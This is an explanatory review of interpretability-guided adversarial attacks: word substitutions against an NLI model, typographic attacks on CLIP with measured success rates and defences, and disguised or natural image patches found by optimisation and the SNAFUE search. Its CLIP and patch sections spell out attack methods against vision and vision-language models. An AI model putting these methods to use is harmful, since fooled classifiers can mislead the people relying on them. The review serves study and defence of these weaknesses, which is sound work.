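For unit 39, the premise was that three women prepare a meal in a kitchen, and the original hypothesis was "The ladies are cooking." The altered hypothesis was "Nobody but the ladies are cooking." The premise leaves open whether anyone besides the women is cooking, so the right answer is "neutral", but the model answered "contradiction".

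The class weights show how one unit could do this. The paper doesn't give unit 39's activation for this example, but the activations it reports for other units range from about 18 to 32. Suppose "nobody" raises unit 39's activation from 0 to 30 and nothing else changes. The score for "entailment" then falls by 3.51, the score for "neutral" falls by 1.59, and the score for "contradiction" rises by 1.41. "Contradiction" gains 4.92 relative to "entailment", mostly because the "entailment" score falls.

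But the paper's own formulas suggest that "nobody" acts through more than one unit. Unit 473 has a formula that is false whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody", and its weights are 0.020 for "entailment" and −0.050 for "contradiction". If adding the word lowered this unit's activation from 30 to 0, "contradiction" would gain another 2.1 over "entailment".

Unit 473 also has a misleading IoU. It scores 0.586, higher than unit 39's 0.465, yet Mu and Andreas label it "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes three words from the hypothesis, which makes it true of nearly every sentence pair. A formula that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the unit is active, so the high score probably reflects little more than unit 473 being active very often.

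A better test of the word would use the hypothesis "Only the ladies are cooking", which has the same meaning but doesn't contain "nobody". If the model stopped answering "contradiction", the word was causing that answer. To test the unit, a researcher could keep the word and ablate unit 39. Mu and Andreas report neither experiment. For unit 133, "near a window" would be a good control for "near a couch", because any added detail might confuse the model.

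### When the model's answer stays the same

The attacks on units 15 and 941 work differently. For unit 15, the original premise describes a woman holding two golf balls and reaching into a golf hole, and the hypothesis is that she is sitting down. The answer was "contradiction". Mu and Andreas then deleted the part about reaching into the hole. The woman might now be sitting, so the correct answer is "neutral", but the model still answered "contradiction".

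For unit 941, the hypothesis was that a couple of people are inside and not standing. The model predicted "entailment" when the premise described two people sitting in a station, who are presumably inside. It made the same prediction when the premise described two people sitting in a pool, although they may be outside.

These are real mistakes, and they fit the formulas. The words that should activate the units are in the hypotheses, which did not change, so both units should have stayed active and kept pushing towards the old answer. But an unchanged answer is weak evidence that any particular unit was responsible. The model may have ignored the edited part of the premise, or treated "station" and "pool" as similar places, with little contribution from unit 15 or unit 941. In the attacks on units 39 and 133, the formula at least predicted that the answer would change, and in which direction.

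### A bias that people already knew about

Earlier work by Gururangan and colleagues, which Mu and Andreas cite, had already found that "nobody" and "sleeping" were the words most strongly associated with the label "contradiction" in the SNLI dataset. The measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance. People wrote the SNLI hypotheses on request, and a simple way to contradict a scene with people in it is to write that nobody is there.

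This kind of bias is a substantial problem in SNLI. Mu's slides cite a model that reached 69% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, compared with 33% for guessing and 78% for the same approach with both sentences. A model can therefore classify most pairs correctly without comparing the two sentences.

Someone with only a list of word statistics could have written the attack with "nobody", but the description of unit 39 shows that a single unit follows this word quite closely, and that unit's class weights favour the expected answer. That gives researchers a specific part of the model to ablate or to watch during training. A correlation in the dataset doesn't guarantee that a model has learned such a unit, although a successful attack with the word would already show that the model is sensitive to it.

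Formulas haven't been shown to find attacks better than word statistics do. A fair comparison would add the words from the formulas and the words with the strongest statistical association separately to the same set of hypotheses, then count the mistakes each group causes. Formulas may do better with less obvious words such as "couch", but the paper doesn't measure this.

Mu and Andreas report a pattern that could help an attacker choose among units. For each unit, they measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. In the language model, accuracy tended to be lower for units with a higher IoU, with a correlation of −0.60. In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. They explain that a rule about a few words is too simple for inference, so a unit that closely fits such a rule is probably following a shortcut, whereas labelled objects are a more sensible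 basis for recognising scenes. A clear description is therefore a possible warning sign in the language model but a mildly good sign in the scene classifier.

### Missing measurements

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) gives no success rate for any of its attacks. Mu and Andreas chose the examples by hand and don't report how many others failed. Their supplement lists descriptions for the first forty units of the scene classifier, to show that they hadn't picked the best ones, but it has no such list for attacks. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer described the attack section as "tantalizing examples, but no large-scale measurements". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, criticises the lack of any "groundedness" validation, roughly a check of the explanations against something outside the method.

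Mu and Andreas themselves warned against treating the explanations as "causal proof that a model is encoding a concept", and against taking a missing explanation as proof that a model has not learned a bias. They also wrote that descriptions of single neurons cannot establish definitive causal chains between inputs and decisions.

### Later work on the descriptions

A formula can only contain concepts that someone has labelled, which is why the unit for vertical rails got such a strange formula. *CoSy* (2024) also lists the need for outlined concepts as a restriction of the method. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes most of the manual work. The user types a list of concepts, a segmentation model outlines them in the images, and the search for formulas then runs as before.

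On 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the mean IoU for the lowest range of activations was 0.212 with the segmentation model's outlines and 0.219 with human ones. For the highest range, it was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. These scores are not strictly comparable, since each depends on the outlines used to compute it, but the automatic outlines seem to be about as useful as the human ones. A researcher who suspects that a unit detects vertical rails can now add "vertical rails" to the list of concepts and run the search again. The result still depends on someone thinking of the right concept and on the segmentation model recognising it.

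*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* replaced the fixed list with open-ended descriptions in ordinary language. The argument was that a predefined set of labels cannot reveal new or unexpected behaviour, which is what an attacker hopes to find. Mu and Andreas had defended formulas on the grounds that anyone can compute their IoU, while a model that writes free descriptions may make mistakes, such as mentioning things that are not in the input.

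## Written words that mislead CLIP

One neuron in OpenAI's CLIP responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, a pair that would not have been on the list of concepts Mu and Andreas used to describe neurons, because that list included only concepts someone had outlined in photographs. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) used neurons like this one to choose words that make CLIP misclassify a photograph when they appear in it. They called this a typographic attack. It often works with handwritten words, so, as OpenAI pointed out, an attacker needs only pen and paper.

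### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on images and captions from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and training brings the vector of an image closer to the vector of its own caption. The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity, which Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, write as

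sim(*I*, *t*) = ⟨M_image(*I*), M_text(*t*)⟩ / (‖M_image(*I*)‖ ‖M_text(*t*)‖)

To classify a photograph *I*, a user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a tabby cat" and picks the sentence *t* with the highest similarity to *I*. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

An ordinary classifier has fixed class weights. In CLIP, the sentence supplies them. Goh and colleagues approximate the score as

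logit = *x*_imgᵀ *W* *x*_text / (‖*x*_img‖ ‖*x*_text‖)

where *x*_img lists the activations of the neurons near the end of the image encoder, *x*_text is the vector of the sentence and *W* is a fixed matrix. The product *W* *x*_text then works as a list of class weights, one for each neuron. The approximation ignores where things are in the image, and they call it somewhat extreme.

An example with invented numbers shows how a written word can change CLIP's answer. Suppose CLIP had only two neurons, one for dogs and one for money. The sentence about a dog gives them weights of 1 and 0, and the sentence about a piggy bank gives them weights of 0 and 1. A photograph of a dog produces activations of 3 and 0.5, so its similarity is 0.99 to "dog" and 0.16 to "piggy bank". If writing "$$$" on the photograph raises the money neuron's activation to 4, the similarities become 0.60 and 0.80. The dog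 neuron's activation is unchanged, but the similarity to "dog" falls because the formula divides by the length of the image vector, which has grown from about 3 to 5.

Researchers can also classify images with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations for labelled photographs. A probe has fixed class weights and doesn't use the text encoder.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

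The term "multimodal neuron" comes from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that responded to one person, such as Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or the written name. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that behave similarly. One responds to photographs of spiders, the word "spider" in an image and the comic character Spider-Man. Here "multimodal" describes units in the image encoder alone, which receives the word as part of the picture.

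"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" mostly studies RN50-x4, a mid-sized CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder and about 2,560 neurons in its last convolutional layer. For each neuron, the researchers looked at feature visualisations, the dataset images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as images. The drawn words are especially useful to an attacker, who can see directly from them which text raises the activation. In a sample of 50 neurons, 76% were interpretable, 18% were polysemantic and 6% made no sense to the researchers.

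A neuron that responds to faces, logos and text is hard to show in one optimised picture. Goh and colleagues therefore steered feature visualisation towards one theme at a time. Let *g*(*x*) be the activations of an early layer for image *x*, and let *f* compute the neuron's activation from them. They trained a linear classifier with weights *w* to recognise the theme, for example text, in *g*(*x*), and then maximised

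*f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w*ᵀ(*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)))

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The added term rewards early activity that both belongs to the theme and raises the neuron's activation.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can give a one-sided impression of what it responds to. For a few neurons, the researchers collected images at every level of activation and labelled them by hand, without seeing how strongly each image activated the neuron. A neuron for East Africa was most active on flags and country names, but at medium levels it responded mostly to people's ethnicity. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, more than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The researchers report no such labelling for the piggy-bank neuron, number 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron.

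Unlike the unit for cats and cars in InceptionV1, this neuron responds to inputs with an obvious common theme. It helps match images to captions, since a photograph that contains a price probably has a caption about buying something, but it causes mistakes when the task is to name the main object.

### Where the idea came from

According to the article, the neurons' strong response to text led the researchers to wonder whether handwriting could mislead the model. The article's list of author contributions suggests that the idea arose less directly. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that the model was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, he proposed typographic attacks as a research direction. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that the attacks worked, with linear probes and with zero-shot classification. The list credits Gabriel Goh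 with discovering multimodal neurons but gives no date, so the discovery may have come before or after Radford's proposal.

Anyone who knows that a model uses the text in a photograph to classify it can guess that a false label will mislead the model. This general idea didn't require a description of any neuron.

To help choose the words, the researchers looked through CLIP's neurons by hand for ones that seemed sensitive to particular text, and found attacks for the classes "piggy bank", "waste container" and "Siamese cat". Voss studied the neurons' responses to drawn dictionary words only after finishing her work on the attacks, so these three attacks probably came from feature visualisations and dataset images.

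The other attacks came from a brute-force search through all ImageNet class names for short ones that misled CLIP when written on a photograph. The search found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library".

### Eight copies of a word on 1,000 photographs

To measure success rates, Goh and colleagues wrote the chosen text on each photograph eight times, using the same font and the same arbitrarily chosen positions throughout. They used 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, of which RN50-x4 classified 74.2% correctly before the attack. An attack counted as a success only if it changed the model's top answer to the target class. In one example, the model's top answer was "Chihuahua" at 17.5%. With "pizza" written on the photograph, "pizza" rose to 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

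The published rates are for linear probes:

| Target class | Text | How they found it | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waste container | trash | looking at neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Siamese cat | meow | looking at neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| piggy bank | $$$ | looking at neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |
| great white shark | shark | searching class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |

The article also gives a maximum success rate of 97%, with around 7% of the pixels changed. None of these four attacks reaches that rate, though "trash" comes closest, so the 97% may come from another word or another run of the experiment. The 95.4% rate is safer to cite because it comes with a specific word and class.

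Because the positions were fixed, the researchers couldn't raise the rates by choosing the best position for each photograph, as Carter and colleagues did with their patches. Sampling error is also small, about 3 percentage points in either direction for "$$$".

Some of the lower rates may understate how strongly the text affects the model. ImageNet contains several kinds of cat and shark. If "meow" made CLIP label a photograph of a kettle "Persian cat", the attack would count as a failure, even though CLIP had responded to the word. The article doesn't report how often this happened.

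It also gives no results for a control text, such as a meaningless string at the same eight positions, which would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from covering the photograph. Covering alone is very unlikely to make the model assign 36.4% of varied photographs to one particular class out of 1,000, so the success rates are good evidence that "$$$" has a specific connection with "piggy bank" in this model, but weaker evidence that the connection runs through neuron 1330.

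### Whether the neurons were needed

For the word "pizza" to mislead CLIP, the model needs only to read the word and associate it with pizza. The attack would work whether the model represented pizza in one neuron or across a thousand.

To use "$$$", the attacker needs to associate the string with an object whose name doesn't contain it. The neuron shows such an association, but most people would guess without it that dollar signs suggest money and that "trash" suggests a waste container. The description of the neuron may still help the attacker choose the class, because ImageNet also has classes for cash machines, slot machines, safes and wallets. "Meow" suggests a cat but gives no reason to prefer a Siamese. The researchers don't make clear whether they predicted these classes or tried the text and saw which class came first.

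A simple baseline would show how much the neurons added. A researcher could draw each candidate text on a blank background, have CLIP rank the 1,000 classes, and use the top class as the target. The researcher could also rank the class names by how similar their text vectors are to that of the attack text.

Goh and colleagues had most of what such a comparison needs. They computed the activations for an image of a word, subtracted the average over many words, and found that words with related meanings were close together. The nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Playstation". A similar list would probably have suggested "trash" for a waste container and might have suggested "$$$" for a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues don't report using such lists to choose attacks, so word similarity alone could perhaps have found all three.

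What some of the neurons respond to suggests effects that word similarity doesn't predict. The neuron that responds to waste containers and "trash" also responds to necklaces. If the attack works mainly through this neuron, and the neuron has a positive weight for the class "necklace", then writing "trash" on a photograph should also raise the score for "necklace".

Other neurons seem to combine concepts because the concepts' names are spelled alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Someone could write "actor" on photographs of lizards and measure whether CLIP's score for "velociraptor" rises. If "factor" raised the score just as much, the spelling would be responsible rather than the meaning of "actor". Success with such an odd pair would support the description of the neuron far more than success with "trash" does,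 but Goh and colleagues don't report such an attack.

The most direct test of whether the attack depends on neuron 1330, the finance neuron, is to ablate it and write "$$$" on the same 1,000 photographs again. If the success rate stayed near 36.4%, the neuron would be unnecessary. OpenAI's researchers did intervene on emotion neurons. On a blank image, they raised the activation of the top neuron for an emotion and confirmed that the score for the matching word increased. They report no comparable test of the finance neuron. Their phrase "forcing the finance neuron to fire" seems to mean adding the text to the picture, which also activates other neurons, including some that respond to letter patterns regardless of meaning.

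Goh and colleagues claimed that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. They tested the attacks only on CLIP and found multimodal neurons in every version of it, so they had no model without such neurons for comparison. A model that represents written and pictured pizza along the same direction across many units should be just as easy to mislead.

### Attention heads that carry text

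Later researchers looked for the parts of CLIP that carry information about written words to the output. They mostly worked with vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compute a vector for each one. An additional vector, the class token, collects information from the patches, and its final value represents the whole image. Attention heads move information between these vectors. Each head assigns the vectors weights that add up to 1 and passes on a weighted sum of what it extracts from them. MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers, process each vector separately.

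Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, wrote a false class name on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained two linear probes on the class token after each layer, one to recover the object and the other the written class. Accuracy for objects rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for written classes stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half, and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model. Attention layers raised both accuracies, while MLP layers tended to lower them.

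A probe shows that the class token contains the information, but not which heads put it there. To find those heads, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated how much of each head's attention to the image fell on the text. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the model. The highest-scoring head also attended more to some unaltered photographs, which contained watermarks or copyright tags, so it evidently responds to text in ordinary pictures as well as added text.

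They then intervened on the heads. A head can direct some of the class token's attention back to the class token itself, which leaves less for the image. Write *A*\* for its weights on the patches and ‖*A*\*‖ for their sum. They replaced the head's weights with

[α, *A*\* · (1 − α) / ‖*A*\*‖]

so that the class token receives α and the patches share the rest in their old proportions. Suppose a head gives 0.6 to the class token and 0.1 and 0.3 to two patches. Setting α to 0.4 raises the patches to 0.15 and 0.45, and setting it to 1 cuts them off completely. When Hufe and colleagues raised α in the text heads, the attacks became less effective. When they lowered it, the attacks became more effective. An effect in both directions is stronger evidence than ablation alone, because damage to the network could explain a loss but probably not a controlled increase.

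The researchers also used this as a defence. They switched off the heads one at a time, starting with the highest scores, kept only the changes that helped against attacks, and stopped before accuracy on normal photographs fell by a full percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy on the attacked ImageNet photographs rose by up to 22 percentage points. It rose by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with real written labels, so the heads matter for real text as well as the artificial text used to select them. Typographic attacks had lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions by up to 22 points, and the defence recovered up to 19.

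Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found text heads by another method. For each head in the last fifth of the layers, they sampled random directions in its output and used gradients to measure whether written text or the rest of the picture contributed more to each direction. They averaged the result over the directions and picked out heads whose average was unusually high for their layer. For the model ViT-H/14, they varied how unusual a head had to be, which changed the number of heads they cut off from the image. The RTA-100 results were:

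| Heads cut off | Correct object | Written word given as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% |
| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% |

Four heads account for roughly half of the improvement. But with 24 heads cut off, the model still gives the written word for 14% of the photographs, so some of the text probably reaches the output by other routes.

Neither group traced the attack to the neurons that Goh and colleagues described. Neuron 1330 is in RN50-x4, a convolutional network whose only attention layer comes after that neuron. The later experiments used separately trained networks with different components, and described attention heads by where they attend, not by what the text means. A head that carries "pizza" presumably carries "$$$" too, so disabling it should stop both attacks without showing how CLIP associates dollar signs with piggy banks.

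The two accounts are compatible. Some heads may carry information about the text to the class token, and a neuron or a direction may then represent the text's meaning together with that of related pictures. Testing this would require studying both parts in the same network.

### Single neurons and larger sets of features

Joseph and colleagues set a neuron in a CLIP vision transformer to a fixed high value on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They did the same with sparse autoencoder features. In a sample of a quarter of the neurons and features in layer 11, the neurons could steer CLIP toward about 50 words and the features toward about 550.

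Features differ from neurons mainly in how many have a strong and specific effect. The share was similar for both, roughly 10% to 15%, but the autoencoder has many more features than the layer has neurons. Some neurons had as strong an effect as the best features, so raising the activation of one finance neuron could plausibly be enough to produce "piggy bank". But the researchers increased the activations until the output stopped changing, and written text may never raise a neuron's activation that far.

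They also suppressed features that were active on images with text, which improved accuracy under typographic attack. This worked best in the middle layers, which roughly matches the results of Hufe and colleagues, whose highest-scoring head in the smallest model was in layer 6 of 12. A feature for text in general again differs from a neuron for finance.

Other defences work on CLIP's output. According to Joseph and colleagues, Materzyńska and colleagues (2022) proposed a learned transformation to make it more robust. This can help only if the output keeps written and pictured objects at least partly separate. The probes in *Dyslexify* support this, since they recovered the written class almost perfectly from the final layer. CLIP's multimodal neurons combine words and pictures, but the model as a whole retains enough information to tell them apart. Written words mislead CLIP because its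 similarity score doesn't use that information to discount the text.

### Handwritten notes and newer models

The largest test with real handwriting, *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes. Each note has an unrelated word written on it, and models must choose between the object and that word. As a control, the researchers covered the writing with the note's colour, which separates the effect of the word from the effect of the note itself. The 2021 test did not include this comparison.

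Over 99 CLIP-like models, the handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. OpenAI's original CLIP models were among the most vulnerable. The table compares two of them with newer models that answer questions about images in words:

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, RN50 | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
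| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the two CLIP models usually labeled the image with the word instead of the object. But these figures aren't comparable with the success rates from 2021, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes.

Both LLaVA models use the ViT-L-14-336 image encoder from the second row, but the larger one answers correctly far more often than CLIP does with the same encoder. The encoder must therefore pass on enough information to distinguish the object from the word, and a stronger language model seems better at using it. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models generally helped, but Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters scored only 71.0%.

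Accuracy on the handwritten notes also depends heavily on the training data, ranging from 68.4% to 91.8% among models with the same architecture, ViT-B-16. A model trained on an unfiltered pool of images and captions scored 88.7%, while one trained only on the pairs from that pool that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches scored 71.2%. This filter probably favours images in which the text repeats the caption, and those images would teach a model to rely on reading. Models trained on unfiltered data may also read less well. Either way, a model's training dataset might predict its vulnerability better than a description of any neuron.

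The defences that work well on CLIP have had little effect on newer systems so far. Liu and colleagues ablated text heads in the image encoders of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, then tested the models on questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL, 1.5 to 1.7 for Gemma 3 and at most 0.2 for InternVL3.5, gains the researchers call substantial. They find text heads by looking for those that send text to a class token. Because these systems have no class token, they used the first image patch instead, and may have missed the relevant heads. Replacing the encoder doesn't reliably help either. When Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder that had done better on the handwritten notes, robustness didn't clearly improve and the model's overall performance fell.

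## Synthesised patches that point to natural ones

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) found that a picture of a traffic light can make a classifier mistake a bee for a fly. Hardly anyone would guess this, whereas most people could have guessed the words that misled CLIP without looking inside the model. The researchers first used an automated search to make patches that fooled the classifier. They then looked at the patches for hints about what the classifier associates with flies, and tested their guess with a second attack that used only natural photographs.

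Ordinary adversarial patches are a poor guide to natural ones. When the researchers optimised the pixels of a patch directly, as Brown and colleagues had done, they got a high-frequency pattern with no recognisable objects. They therefore limited the search to pictures that an image generator can produce.

### Searching inside an image generator

The generator came from BigGAN, a generative adversarial network. This kind of network pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into a picture, with a discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The generator computes several layers of activations, called latents, as it produces the picture. Changing the latents can alter a shape, a texture or a whole object rather than a single pixel.

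The search looks for a change δ to the latents that minimises

E over *x*, *t*, *l* of { L_x-ent[*C*(*A*(*x*, δ, *t*, *l*)), *y*_targ] + L_reg[*A*(*x*, δ, *t*, *l*)] }

Here *x* is a photograph, *t* is a random transformation such as blurring or rotation, and *l* is a position in the photograph. The function *A* generates the patch, transforms it and pastes it into *x* at *l*. *C* is the classifier under attack, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and *y*_targ is the target class. The cross-entropy L_x-ent is minus the logarithm of the probability that *C* gives to the target class, so it is small when *C* gives this wrong class a high probability.

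E is an average over photographs, transformations and positions, as in the formula of Brown and colleagues. The search finds patches that work on bees if all the photographs show bees, and "universal" patches if the photographs span all of ImageNet.

The second part, L_reg, controls what the patch looks like:

L_reg(*a*) = λ₁ TV(*a*) + λ₂ L_logistic[*D*(*P*(*a*))] + λ₃ H[*C*′(*P*(*a*))] − λ₄ L_x-ent[*C*′(*P*(*a*)), *y*_targ]

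*P*(*a*) is the patch, cut out of the altered image *a* and resized. The λs set how much each term counts.

- TV, the total variation, measures differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low discourages fine noise.
- The term with *D*, the discriminator, favours patches that look like real images.
- H is the entropy of the answers that a classifier *C*′ gives for the patch alone. It is low when *C*′ is confident in some class, whichever class that is.
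- The last term has a minus sign, so it penalises patches that resemble the target. If *C*′ gives the target class a probability of 50%, the term is −0.7λ₄. At 1% it is −4.6λ₄, which the search prefers.

The last three terms are meant to disguise the patch. Without them, a patch designed to produce the answer "fly" might simply be a picture of a fly, which would teach the researchers nothing. For *C*′ they used classifiers trained to resist adversarial images, because these made the patches easier to interpret.

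The disguise is sometimes incomplete. One patch with the target "pufferfish" looked like a crane, and the ResNet-50 classified it as a crane when shown the patch as a full image. But the crane had the colours and patterning of a pufferfish, and the researchers suspected that these stand out more when the patch is small.

They also tried changing part of the latents of a whole generated scene, and cutting out irregular shapes instead of squares. Square patches, which covered one-sixteenth of the image, were generally the most successful.

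### A bee, coloured circles and a traffic light

Casper and colleagues wanted to make an image classifier mistake bees for flies, so they synthesised several patches and looked for motifs that resembled natural objects. The patches showed coloured circles, and they guessed that the classifier treats bee features combined with colourful balls as evidence for "fly". A traffic light has coloured circles, so they pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

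The second attack tested the interpretation that came from the first. The test was necessary because a synthesised patch can fool a classifier through details that nobody notices, which the researchers call "hidden motifs". A traffic light from an ordinary photograph contains nothing that the optimiser put there, so if the circles are the only thing it shares with the synthesised patches, they are probably what fools the classifier. The researchers also made their guess before they saw the result, and it could easily have been wrong.

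The researchers left out the three disguise terms here and kept only the total variation term. The search therefore had no reason to avoid parts of a fly, and the circles may even be a crude version of a fly's eyes. The network's response to the traffic light is still a mistake, since nobody would confuse a traffic light with a fly. But only the person choosing the natural object made sure that the final attack didn't simply contain the target.

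The numbers are less impressive than they first appear, partly because the 97% comes from one photograph. The researchers had 50 photographs of bees and published the six on which the traffic light raised the probability of "fly" the most. An object that worked on only 12% of the photographs could supply six such examples. The researchers also allowed up to ten natural patches per attack and don't report how many failed.

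Besides coloured circles, a traffic light has a dark rectangular housing and glowing lamps in a row. To test whether the coloured circles matter, a researcher could paste in the same traffic light with its lamps painted grey, and then billiard balls, which have the circles without the housing. The paper reports neither comparison.

The interpretation applies only to bees. When the researchers synthesised patches to turn traffic lights into flies, the patches looked different, and the natural patches based on them did not produce the target class. The likely reason, as with the baseball and the whale, is that a bee already supplies most of the evidence for an insect, so the circles only have to add enough to change the classification.

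This dependence on the original photograph could make the method better than plain feature visualisation for some attacks. The researchers also optimised images for the "fly" output alone and found little that resembled a traffic light. In another attack, a blue object changed the classification from "Indian elephant" to "African elephant", yet the images optimised for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". They judged this by eye from six images per class, so the evidence is only suggestive.

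### Printed patches and other classifiers

Natural pictures of the target class make surprisingly weak patches. When Casper and colleagues pasted them into random photographs, the classifier's mean confidence in the target class was 0.24%, or 0.18% for pieces cut from the centre. The synthesised patches did far better, even though the researchers counted only those that the classifier did not classify as the target when shown alone. Either the generator exaggerates the features the classifier responds to, or it adds details that photographs lack, and only a further test with natural objects can show which.

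To test whether the patches still work when printed, the researchers made 100 disguised universal patches, printed the ten best and photographed each one beside each of nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. Mean confidence in the target class over the 90 photographs was 31.2%, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. The standard deviation was 31.8 percentage points, so the patches must have worked very well in some photographs and hardly at all in others. These were the ten best patches, so an average one would presumably do worse.

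The attacks need access to the classifier's internal values, because the search uses gradients. The researchers tested whether they could attack a classifier without that access by optimising patches against seven other networks and then trying them on the ResNet-50. Many failed, but a "sizable fraction" reached a mean confidence above 10%, and the paper shows the best five of 64. It probably helped that two of the seven networks were also ResNet-50s, though trained differently.

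Training on the attacks reduced the weakness. For five pairs of similar classes, including the three pairs from the activation atlas, the researchers trained the network on 1,024 images, half of them altered. They altered images of both classes, so the network couldn't identify the class from the presence of a patch. Accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by 42 percentage points on average, and by 60 points for square patches.

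A similar experiment could have tested the interpretation of the bee patches. If training on the synthesised circles also stopped the traffic light from fooling the model, that would be good evidence that both attacks use the same feature. The researchers don't report trying it.

### Replacing the person with a search

It took a person to notice the circles and think of a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell replaced both steps with a comparison of activations. They called the method SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings", and used it to attack a ResNet-18. For each pair of a source class and a target class, it works as follows:

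1. Synthesise 30 patches that turn the source class into the target class, and keep the ten strongest.
2. Run these ten patches and a large pool of natural images through the classifier, and record the activations in the layer just before the class scores. This list of 512 numbers is the image's embedding.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each natural image's embedding and those of the ten patches.
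4. Discard every natural image for which the classifier has the target class among its ten most likely answers. Keep the 300 images most similar to any of the synthesised patches.
5. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class. Keep the ten that raise the probability of the target class the most.

The paper gives the size of the pool as 265,457 images, although the datasets it lists add up to 245,457. The images include objects, scenes and close-ups of surfaces, and need no labels. Every attack can reuse their embeddings, so the search takes much less computation than pasting each image into photographs of every class.

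Before the comparison, the method gives each unit *j* a weight according to how consistently the ten patches activate it:

*w*ⱼ = 1 − cvⱼ if cvⱼ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

where cvⱼ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation over the ten patches, divided by its mean. A unit with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. If the standard deviation were 3, the weight would be 0. More successful patches also count for more than less successful ones. The weighted embeddings act as an interpretation that nobody has put into words: they pick out a pattern of activations that successful patches share.

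A natural image can match this pattern and still fail in the attack. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of the activations and ignores their strength, so a close match may activate the right units too weakly. The embedding also describes the image alone, but in the attack the image covers only about 15% of a photograph. The fifth step removes matches that don't work in practice.

The filter in the fourth step serves the same purpose as the penalty for resembling the target, but it isn't perfect. To get hippopotamuses classified as Indian elephants, SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants, which the filter had missed.

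### Nine old attacks and many new ones

SNAFUE reproduced nine earlier ImageNet copy-paste attacks, which insert a natural image patch into a normal photograph. Three came from the activation atlas, three from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* and three from the work with the traffic light. The nine don't include Mu and Andreas's attacks because their classifiers were trained on another dataset. In most cases SNAFUE found features similar to the ones people had found by hand, along with some new ones.

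For a broader search, the researchers paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. This gave 5,000 pairs and, with ten natural patches per pair, 50,000 patches. They also tried 100 pairs of unrelated classes, with clothing as the source and traffic-related objects as the target, because a vehicle's vision system might fail to detect a pedestrian.

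| Natural patches | Share that worked on at least half of the photographs |
|---|---|
| Ten per pair, similar classes | 6.9% |
| Best one per pair, similar classes | about 19% |
| Control: pieces of target-class pictures, same screening | 10.4% |
| Ten per pair, clothing to traffic | 0.1% |

The 6.9% amounts to 3,451 patches. The researchers reported hundreds of sets of vulnerabilities, many of them easy to describe. Pasting a cat onto an envelope makes the network classify the image as "carton", and pasting a young child onto a bicycle built for two makes it classify the image as "tricycle". The researchers attributed these two errors to biases in the dataset, which presumably contains many pictures of cats in cardboard boxes. They thought other errors came from how the network represents images. Black and white birds pushed its output towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula",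 and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab".

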